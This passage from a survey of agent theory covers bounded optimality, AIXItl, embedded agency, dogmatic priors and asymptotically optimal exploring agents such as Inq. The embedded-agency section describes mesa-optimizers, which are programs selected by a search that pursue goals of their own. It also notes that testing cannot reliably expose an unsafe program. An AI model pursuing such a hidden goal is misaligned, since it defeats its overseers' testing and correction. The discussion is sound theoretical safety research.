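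The slack also allows one program to serve many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian take the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some small unit of time, and run them one after another. Suppose a program designed for the actual deadline delivers its answer at time $t$. The first deadline in the doubling series that is no earlier than $t$ is less than $2t$, and running every program in the series up to that point takes less than $4t$. So on a machine four times as fast, the combined program produces an answer at least as good by time $t$. To stop at the right moment, it still needs either a signal when the deadline arrives or a target quality set in advance. In the mail-sorting simulation, the combined program on a fourfold faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialized sequences across the whole range of arrival rates.

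Four is a modest factor, but the definition puts no limit on $k$. Russell and Subramanian say the property would be satisfying unless $k$ were enormous.

### AIXItl

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) adds limits on computation to AIXI. The resulting agent, *AIXItl*, competes with every program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ computation steps to choose each action. The basic idea is to run all of these programs and use the best output. Identifying the best output is difficult because the expected future reward under the universal prior is not computable.

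Hutter requires each candidate program to output an action and a number called its claimed reward. A program could win every comparison by outputting a huge number, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that, after every possible history, the claimed reward is no higher than the program's expected reward under the universal prior.

Before its first action, AIXItl checks every string of $l_P$ bits to see whether it encodes such a proof in a fixed logical system. It keeps the programs that have valid proofs and are at most $l$ bits long. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program exceeds $t$ steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its claim to zero. It then takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

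Hutter's theorem covers every program that respects the limits $l$ and $t$ and whose reward claims are justified by a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. After every history, AIXItl claims at least as much reward as any such program, but these claims may be far below the rewards the programs would earn. Even superb performance does not count in this comparison without a short proof of its value. Hutter doubts that good decisions beyond a certain complexity ever come entirely without justification, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a bound on reward in reasonable time. Each claim also assumes that the program stays in control, while AIXItl may switch to another program at the next step. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from a player with a different strategy.

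The set-up time grows in proportion to $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$, and the time for each action to $2^l t$. For programs of only 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40,000 years for each action, even if every candidate needed just one step. The set-up takes longer still, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXItl thus matches its competitors' claims with only a constant-factor increase in running time, but that factor, $2^l$, is the kind of enormous constant that Russell and Subramanian exclude. AIXItl cannot run on a machine limited to $t$ steps per action, so the theorem does not identify the bounded-optimal program for that machine.

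A later proposal, *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), removes the limit on program length and replaces the time limit with models of computation in which every program eventually stops. This widens the class of environments the agent can consider, but takes the agent further from what a particular machine can run.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

AIXI has a one-line definition, and AIXItl is a short program because its description only has to specify three limits. Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no program this simple can both run on a real computer and learn to predict almost anything.

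Legg considers sequences of zeros and ones. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors. For any computable predictor $p$, a second program can run $p$ on the sequence so far and output the opposite of what $p$ predicts. $p$ is wrong at every step of the resulting sequence. The second program consists of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$.

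A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits itself. Legg also constructs predictors that come close to this minimum. But for any fixed system of mathematical axioms, once $n is large enough, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do so, which would give a short description of a predictor that must be complex. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms the limit on $n$ is on the order of 1,000 bits. The results extend to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict which actions will lead to it.

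The sequences that force this complexity take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol some program generates in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. That predictor runs exponentially many programs, so its simplicity is of little practical use. If complexity also counts running time, Legg's original argument applies again, because inverting a prediction takes barely longer than making it. Any program that a given machine can run, including the bounded-optimal one, therefore fails on some sequence that a slightly larger and faster machine could generate.

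### Naming the best program and finding it

Critics of bounded optimality object that the definition specifies the best program but gives no method for finding it. Nobody can test every program that fits into eight megabytes. Even arranging known rules can be hard. John Binder showed that any algorithm that looks up the deadline distribution point by point needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case, and the table method avoids this only when the running times are small whole numbers.

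Russell replies that researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments, such as the mail sorter, solve the problem there, and work toward richer ones. Russell and Subramanian expect the best designs for larger machines to be "rather arcane" and expect learning to play a large part in finding them. They hope to prove that a learning process converges on the best design in some class, without having to write that design down. This fits Legg's conclusion that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

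The reply defends the definition convincingly, since a standard can be useful before anyone knows how to meet it, but it is a weaker defense of the research program. The proofs cover fixed lists of rules, and Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve in larger classes of programs. The theory establishes that a best program exists for a modern AI system's hardware, but it gives no estimate of how far the system falls short of that program.

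*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a related gap: an agent with limited resources cannot be expected to calculate probabilities that obey the laws of probability, because checking their consistency also takes computation. Logical induction addresses this problem with a theory of how a program can assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled. But it provides no upper bound on what an agent with limited resources can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

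*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces AIXItl's proofs with a track record. Its agent faces a long series of decisions, which may include bets on the digits of $\pi$ or games against other agents. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. It can therefore adopt a good strategy that has no short proof of its value, although it loses reward when it tests bad strategies.

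Other current work studies how an agent should divide its resources between thinking and acting. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes research that values a computation by how much it should improve the decision, minus a penalty for the resources used in deliberating, and work that applies this principle to language models. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds money, risk and human attention to the resources an AI agent can use in deciding what to do.

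In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) measures the work needed to obtain a program separately from the work needed to run it. One example is a row of black and white cells in which each cell repeatedly updates according to its own color and its neighbor's. A program that simulates every round needs 524,800 updates to calculate one cell's color after 1,024 rounds. A short program can get the same answer by comparing two cells of the original row, but someone first has to discover that this works.

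He also describes a search that is certain to finish. It tests every candidate routine up to a fixed length on a set of training tasks and runs each one alongside an exhaustive method, so a candidate that never stops cannot block the search. The selected routine needs no more total work on those tasks than the exhaustive method does alone. It may not reduce the work at all on tasks outside the training set.

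## The case for a new theory of embedded agents, and the case for repairing the old one

Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a theory of agents inside the world needs new concepts. They think AIXI is worth studying even though no computer can run it, just as a theorist might study an algorithm too slow to use because it explains something about faster ones. AIXI explains how an agent can learn by weighing hypotheses when one of them is good enough. But an embedded agent also faces problems that are missing from AIXI's formula, so a better approximation of the formula would not solve them.

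"Embedded Agency" sorts the problems of embedded agents into four overlapping areas: choosing an action when the agent is part of what it reasons about, modeling a world larger than itself, trusting its successors, and keeping its own parts from working against each other.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

AIXI can compare all possible actions because its formula treats them as free inputs to the environment. An embedded agent's actions are part of the world, and an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do. It then has to evaluate other actions while knowing that it will not take them. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of an outcome given one of those actions is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the action's probability, which is zero.

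A program that relies on proofs to make decisions can choose wrongly, as the *five-and-ten problem* shows. A program can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it should take the \$10. It has its own complete source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. The program spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

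This looks safe, but with enough time to search, the program always takes the 5. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Let $S$ be the statement "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The program does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
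3. Therefore, if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. The program can prove this much, because it has all the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", the theorem is $\Box(\Box S\rightarrow S)\rightarrow\Box S$.
5. So $S$ has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the 5.

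The program makes no logical error, and $S$ is true. It takes the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More computing time does not help, and the program never determines what taking the 10 would have paid.

One remedy they consider is to have the program search for short proofs first and act on whichever one it finds. The program then takes the 10 in this simple world, but in an equivalent world whose code is harder to predict, the shortest proof can again be spurious. Another remedy is to give the agent some uncertainty about its own action. This would prevent the division by zero, but the agent might then imagine the wrong alternatives. An agent that almost always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Expecting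 a damaged agent to get into trouble, it would keep turning left for a bad reason.

Occasional random actions provide real evidence, but only about actions that nobody can predict. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job steals only on rare, random occasions. An interviewer who can read the applicant's program may overlook this, but would reject an applicant whose normal policy is to steal. The results of random theft would therefore mislead an agent about the results of regular theft.

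Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent that is part of the world should imagine the option it rejects. People take the \$10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that future machines will fail to. But describing the problem as a choice between two bills already separates the agent from the rest of the world, and AIXI's formula relies on the same separation.

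### A world that does not fit inside the agent

AIXI holds a complete model of every candidate environment, so it must be larger than any of them. An embedded agent cannot hold even one complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent itself.

This problem affects prediction less than action. Suppose a forecaster incurs a loss of $\log(1/p)$ for giving probability $p$ to what then happens. If a Bayesian forecaster gives a hypothesis prior weight $w$, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most $\log(1/w)$, even if all the hypotheses are false. Solomonoff induction's total loss therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the optimality results for AIXI's actions require a grain of truth.

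If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian assumes it lands heads either 40 or 60 percent of the time and initially considers the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore about 58 to 1 for 60 percent when heads are ten ahead, and about 58 to 1 for 40 percent when tails are ten ahead. A fair coin will keep producing leads of this size in both directions, so the Bayesian will repeatedly become nearly certain of one false hypothesis and then the other.

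Even an agent with the right model may not know what the model implies. It might know the laws of physics and the starting conditions but lack the time to calculate the outcome. A standard Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but no computable set of probabilities can reflect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The world may also react to the agent's model. If a construction crew can see a map of the road it is building and decides to prove the map wrong, no map of the finished road can be accurate.

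### Successors and subsystems

An agent that learns, rewrites its program or builds a better machine passes its goals on to something more capable than itself. An embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment, so keeping its own goals is much the same task as building a successor that shares them. The agent has to trust the successor even though it can't predict everything the successor will do, much as a traveler plans the drive to a new city but not every step after arriving.

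Standard Bayesian theory cannot describe an agent that trusts its future self without being able to predict what it will do. An agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and knows that its future self will follow a particular optimal policy, can already predict its future self's actions. Löb's theorem adds a further obstacle, because an agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self on the grounds that it trusts whatever its own reasoning concludes.

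The successor also needs the right goal, which the first agent may be unable to write out exactly. Optimizing a rough measure of that goal tends to give disappointing results. For example, a coach who selects basketball players by height alone will usually get a team that plays less well than one would expect from its height.

The same difficulty can arise within one agent. AIXI is a single formula, while a physical agent has to divide its work. If an agent that builds houses creates a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, it may do so at the expense of the house. This can also happen by accident, when a search over many programs finds one that pursues a goal of its own. Such a program, called a *mesa-optimizer*, performed well enough to be selected, but its goal may differ from the goal of the search. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people who want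 many other things.

Demski and Garrabrant show why testing cannot fully remove this risk. Suppose a program should output 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some unsafe programs output 1 for an extremely long time before the first 0, so a tester who cannot understand the code has to wait longer than the slowest unsafe program of the same length takes to output a 0. That waiting time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. A tester who understands the code might not need to wait at all.

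Demski and Garrabrant argue that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems using concepts of agency that fail even in a choice between two banknotes. They also think researchers are unlikely to resolve all of these confusions merely by making AI more capable. The gaps they identify in the theory are real, but they do not say what particular accidents would follow from ignoring these gaps, so their argument is hard to check against the behavior of actual systems.

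### An agent made of bits on the environment's tape

Optimality does not require a boundary between agent and world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary in two stages. Its *space-embedded* agent keeps its program and memory in the environment, which can overwrite both, but an unlimited external computer still runs the program. The environment also does the computing for the *space-time-embedded* agent, which is a string of bits on a tape that the environment reads and writes like the rest of its memory. This second model has no special channel for actions or percepts, and it needs no separate time limit because the environment determines how much computing the string receives.

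A designer chooses the initial string $\pi_1$, which may have at most $l$ bits. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be the designer's best estimate of how the universe works, which gives the probability of each possible next tape. A utility function $u$ scores the tape's history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\left[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\right]$$

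and the optimal agent is the initial string with the highest $V(\pi_1)$. The limit on length guarantees that a best string exists.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, but after the first step it can grow, move or merge with its surroundings. It scores 1 at each step as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The optimal initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, which may require the agent to detect and avoid gliders.

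The definition also avoids the puzzle about choice, because it ranks strings by what happens to them and doesn't require the agent to imagine alternatives. Orseau and Ring accept that, as a result, only the programmer who writes the initial string makes a genuine choice, and that the programmer is also part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant see this as the model's shortcoming, because it measures an agent's intelligence from the position of an extremely intelligent designer outside the universe, a position an embedded agent cannot take.

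Wyeth and Hutter raise a different objection. They grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The heart example supports their doubt, because the rules of the Game of Life leave an isolated two-by-two block of live cells unchanged. If no gliders arrive, a heart of this shape gets a perfect score without sensing or learning anything. Whether the optimal string is an intelligent agent or an inert block therefore depends entirely on $\rho$ and $u$, about which the theory assumes almost nothing.

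AIXI's stronger assumptions lead to theorems about its behavior, such as the limit on prediction errors. Orseau and Ring offer no comparable theorem about the optimal string. They observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, there is for every agent some environment that always gives it reward 0 and all other agents reward 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. They also admit that they know far too little about $\rho$, the universe itself. The objection is thus convincing if the model is meant to explain how intelligent agents work. The model succeeds as a definition of the best embedded agent, though like bounded optimality it identifies a best program without providing a way to find it.

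### Small changes to AIXI

Wyeth, one of Hutter's doctoral students, wants to repair the theory of AIXI. He agrees that the Cartesian boundary is unrealistic, but he thinks critics have mostly asserted AIXI's failures without proving them. He and Hutter began their study after Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. They obtained both positive and negative results for joint AIXI, a version that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

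Wyeth also supports repair by pointing out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate. Evolution seems to have dealt with the practical dangers by cruder means, such as pain. The usual training of large language models does not address embeddedness either, though many people expect these models to lead to general intelligence. If engineers can work around the problem in those systems, Wyeth sees no reason why a small change to AIXI could not do the same.

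The human example shows that an agent can be competent without a correct theory of its place in the world. A person who believes in an immaterial soul still has reflexes that protect the head. The example gives less support to the claim that the necessary change is small, because evolution found solutions such as these reflexes through an enormous number of trials, and the creatures that failed left no descendants. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution built human brains without understanding any of these puzzles, but they want a theory so that AI developers do not have to depend on that kind of search.

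Wyeth's argument for a precise study of the failures is stronger. When complexity theorists meet an obstacle, they often prove a theorem about what is impossible and why. A proof that approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, for example, might help developers build useful systems that cannot do so either.

Wyeth has since moved closer to the critics. He first presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now presents them as responses and considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), he also gives up the hope that AIXI theory can directly explain reasoning with limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's power would never need a calculator or a notepad, so a theory of that agent explains little about how to use them. He credits Demski with persuading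 him. In the same work, he also marks as broken one of his own theorems, about agents that trust their future choices.

The two approaches also overlap. Meulemans and colleagues extended AIXI to embedded agents, and one of them names Demski and Garrabrant among the main inspirations for that work. MIRI researchers helped develop *reflective oracles*, devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. These led to a reflective version of AIXI whose environment can contain equally powerful agents.

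### Whether "embedded" must also mean "resource-limited"

Part of the dispute is about the word "embedded". Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents must learn with limited resources and are therefore not Bayesian. Reflective AIXI is Bayesian and has unlimited computing power, yet it can be part of a world that contains equally powerful agents. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications* and the discussion that followed, the blogger nostalgebraist concludes that Demski and Garrabrant's usage seems to exclude reflective AIXI by definition.

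nostalgebraist nevertheless doubts that such ideals can guide real agents. AIXI searches over all strategies, while a practical agent has to follow one of them. It would be odd to describe a successful chess player as approximating the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance". The player may make similar moves but is not following the rule. By the same reasoning, reflective AIXI explains why an agent with its own powers is well designed, but not whether an actual robot is.

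Wyeth separates the two ideas with the example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If the robot were AIXI, it would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. The failure comes from a physical influence that bypasses the robot's sensors, and more computing power would not prevent it.

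The five-and-ten problem does not depend on scarce computing power either. The program fails when it has enough time to find the spurious proof, and it would take the \$10 if it stopped earlier. A repaired theory could therefore address the problem while still assuming unlimited computation. Wyeth's reflective version of AIXI gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it cannot divide by zero when it considers an action it does not expect to take. He leaves open how it behaves when learning pushes that probability very close to zero. The problem of a world too large to model does depend on limited resources, and he agrees that AIXI theory has little to offer there.

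The separation creates a problem because any agent inside a universe with limited computation is itself limited. Wyeth warns that a theory of unlimited embedded agents might therefore be a "theory of nothing". Theorists could study the limit as computers grow larger, but the result may depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than that of the world around it.

### The questions that divide the two camps

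Apart from the choice of words, the disagreement comes down to several questions of fact:

- Does a slightly modified AIXI fail inside a realistic world? A theorem could settle this for any particular modification. The new laboratory described in *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026) is dedicated to AI safety based on AIXI, and its list of open questions still includes how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.
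- Does a clean theory of agents with limited resources exist? Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, doubts it. He compares agency to biological life, which follows some general principles but works through many different mechanisms. One critic replies that the flaws in the present theory are clues to a better one, as flaws in classical physics were before Einstein. Another adds that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth answers that this describes what such a theory would be like and does not prove that there is one.
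- How will AI systems improve themselves? A system that rewrites its own program and must prove the new version trustworthy runs into the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, observes that self-improvement so far looks more like faster software engineering, and suggests that objections about embeddedness may matter less if progress stays relatively gradual.
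- Does safety depend on a general theory of agency? Wyeth regards AI safety as an engineering problem with scientific parts, comparable to landing a person on the moon. A critic accepts the comparison but thinks the field has only reached the stage of the basic rocket equation. Wyeth agrees that researchers lack concepts they need for alignment, such as an exact account of what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He expects more progress from working on those specific gaps than from a general theory.

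## What the optimality guarantees are worth when their assumptions hold

If an agent stands outside its environment, nothing in the environment copies or reads it, and it has all the computing power AIXI needs, then the theorems about AIXI apply exactly as stated. Even so, they guarantee less than the word "optimal" suggests. AIXI's choices depend on its prior, and the prior depends on the choice of reference computer, which determines the length of each program.

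Changing the reference computer raises the limit on Solomonoff induction's prediction errors by at most the length of a program that translates between the two computers. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's actions have no such protection, by constructing reference computers on which AIXI behaves very badly.

### Two bad priors

The *indifference prior* is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. The prior's reference computer treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. It runs the rest of the program as an ordinary computer would, but swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the mask has a 1.

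With a lifetime of two steps, every ordinary program now comes in four versions, with the masks 00, 01, 10 and 11. The versions are equally long, so they have the same prior probability. Whatever two actions the agent takes, the program receives each of the four possible pairs of actions in exactly one version. The agent therefore expects the same rewards from every policy, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

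This computer is artificial, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than planned. The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling because it needs much less distortion. It can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always press A".

Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation, it gives reward 0 forever. The new prior combines this environment with the usual mixture in the ratio $1:\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing environment has a probability of $1/1.1$, or about 0.909, and the usual mixture has the remaining 0.091. Deviating earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the usual mixture, so its value is at most

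$$\frac{1}{1.1}\times 0+\frac{0.1}{1.1}\times 1\approx 0.091$$

While the agent obeys the policy, both components predict the same percepts. Obeying is therefore worth whatever the usual mixture expects from the policy, and AIXI obeys as long as that value is above 0.1. These shared predictions also keep the components' probabilities at 0.909 and 0.091, so experience does not weaken the dogma. AIXI stops obeying only if the policy's prospects become so poor that it has little to lose.

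An AIXI with a dogma in favor of button A, which gives a reward of 0.5, would never find out that button B gives a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If its dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right, it keeps to that policy, even though tossing a coin would get one in two right.

Some such priors would remain even if we accepted only computers that can imitate a standard computer, and be imitated by it, with short translation programs. Leike and Hutter calculate that for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic computer needs at most four extra bits to run a program written for the ordinary one. The translation program for the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary computer and the enforced policy, so it is short if the policy is simple. Four bits raise the limit on prediction errors by only four, but they can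 be enough to stop an agent from ever pressing B. The test also requires someone to choose the standard computer. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting computers according to how easily they simulate one another, but the weights he was looking for do not exist.

AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on computation, can also fail because of the choice of reference computer. Leike describes a reference computer that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the computer works normally. But the proof system that AIXItl uses cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that any program's claimed reward is justified, and AIXItl has no program to run.

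### The intelligence score and Pareto optimality

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score uses the same reference computer as AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different reference computer.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the scale used to score policies. Suppose the scale gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any margin, there is a scale on which that policy scores within that margin of the top score.

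Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, not just AIXI, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy, even though it has the advantage of not depending on the prior.

Even the policy "always press A" is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The rival must act differently after some history, for example by pressing B on the fourth round. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of the first three rounds, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent presses A and reward 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any policy, even one that no program can compute, because the environment only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call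 these "buddy environments". They are so simple that Pareto optimality is also trivial for much smaller classes of environments.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both objective and nontrivial, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. AIXI is still guaranteed to have accurate expectations about its own policy, but so is an agent with a dogma in favor of A.

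### Whether refusing to explore is a defect

Wyeth finds these results natural and does not think they count against the theory. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a reference computer amounts to giving the agent some knowledge. In prediction, data eventually correct a poor choice, but an agent that acts may never collect the data it needs because it avoids tests it considers too risky. Wyeth regards this caution as reasonable and doubts that a general agent could do better. He adds that people can still correct AIXI's mistakes by giving it a suitable history to learn from, instead of letting it find out for itself what its actions do.

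That remedy would overcome the dogma in favor of A. If a person pressed B for the agent and a reward followed, the agent could rule out the punishing environment at once. But the person would have to know that B was worth demonstrating and safe to press. A slightly different prior could also put high weight on an environment that punishes only presses made after the demonstration.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI's good behavior depends on a good prior. The reply is a convincing defense of Bayesian caution, but it gives no reason to expect AIXI to do well under an arbitrary universal prior. A guarantee for every environment requires a standard that does not average over a prior.

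### Performing well in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is such a standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap at step $t$ between the value of the best policy from that point on and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

$$\Delta_t\to 0$$

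and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t\to 0$$

If the environment or the agent involves chance, the condition has to hold with probability 1. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as their share of the agent's steps shrinks to zero. For example, an agent with a large gap at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no gap at other steps, fails the strong standard but meets the weak one, with only twenty bad steps in the first million.

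Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, as Lattimore and Hutter report. Strong asymptotic optimality implies the weak form, so AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal either.

The reason is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that fits the two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to B giving 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible starting rounds, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

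At the start, B has a 25 percent chance of paying immediately. Pressing it once and returning to A if it fails is worth 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from A alone. But suppose the agent presses B at round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never pay is now $102/103$. Another attempt is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

so the agent presses A from then on. If B starts to pay at round 101, the agent misses half of the available reward forever.

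Orseau proves that no choice of prior avoids this. In his example environment, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and exploring leads to a run of zero rewards long enough to cover nearly all of the future that the agent still gives weight to. If AIXI explored there infinitely often, it would learn to expect almost no reward each time it began exploring. But it always assigns this environment at least its prior probability $w$, and it knows that an agent can get 0.5 there, so it always expects at least $0.5w$. These two expectations contradict each other, so AIXI must stop exploring at some step. In an environment that is identical up to that step but rewards exploration afterwards, AIXI still stops exploring and permanently gets less reward than it could.

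### Agents that keep exploring

An agent can meet the weak standard if it keeps exploring forever but does so less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent for environments without randomness and a constant discount factor. It keeps a list of all computable environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log n$ steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed planning horizon, but they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

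Later agents choose their experiments more carefully. *BayesExp*, by Tor Lattimore, maximizes expected reward until the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. It then explores for a whole planning horizon, choosing the actions from which it expects to learn the most. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

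*Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a whole planning horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps some probability, so the agent draws it repeatedly and learns what the best policy achieves. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best policy's goes to zero. This property differs slightly from weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly optimal, but Leike left open whether it has both properties. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it infinitely often starts tests that sacrifice a lot of reward, and it carries each one through to the end.

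*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which meets the strong standard. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take an exploratory step. Given its prior, Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. By the time it rarely explores, Inq can accurately predict the results of any course of action over its planning horizon, including courses it does not take.

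Cohen and colleagues compared simplified versions of these agents in square grids where one cell dispensed rewards. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling agent often sampled a hypothesis that put the reward beyond its planning range, and it then moved at random.

### Two theorems that seem to conflict

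Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, even when the environments are deterministic too. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal over a larger class of environments. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, because Inq chooses some of its actions at random.

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that gives exactly one action for each history, so their agents are deterministic. In one environment, pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives 0. Whenever the agent begins a long run of "down", its value at that moment is clearly below the optimum, so to be strongly optimal it must stop making such runs after some step $T$. A second environment looks the same, but "down" gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent has completed a long run of it after step $T$. The agent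 never discovers this, and its value is always at least a quarter below the optimum.

A randomizing agent has no such step $T$. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the expected loss at each step goes to zero, yet it never stops exploring. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 28 times in the first trillion. Inq also makes a new random decision at every step of an expedition, so its value, unlike Thompson sampling's, does not collapse when an expedition begins.

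The discount function does not explain the conflict, because the negative theorem holds for every computable one, including the constant discount factor that Inq can use. It does matter for other results:

| Result | Policies covered | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| No strongly optimal policy exists (Lattimore and Hutter) | Deterministic | Any computable discount function |
| No weakly optimal policy exists (Lattimore and Hutter) | Deterministic | Weight $1/(k(k+1))$ for step $k$ |
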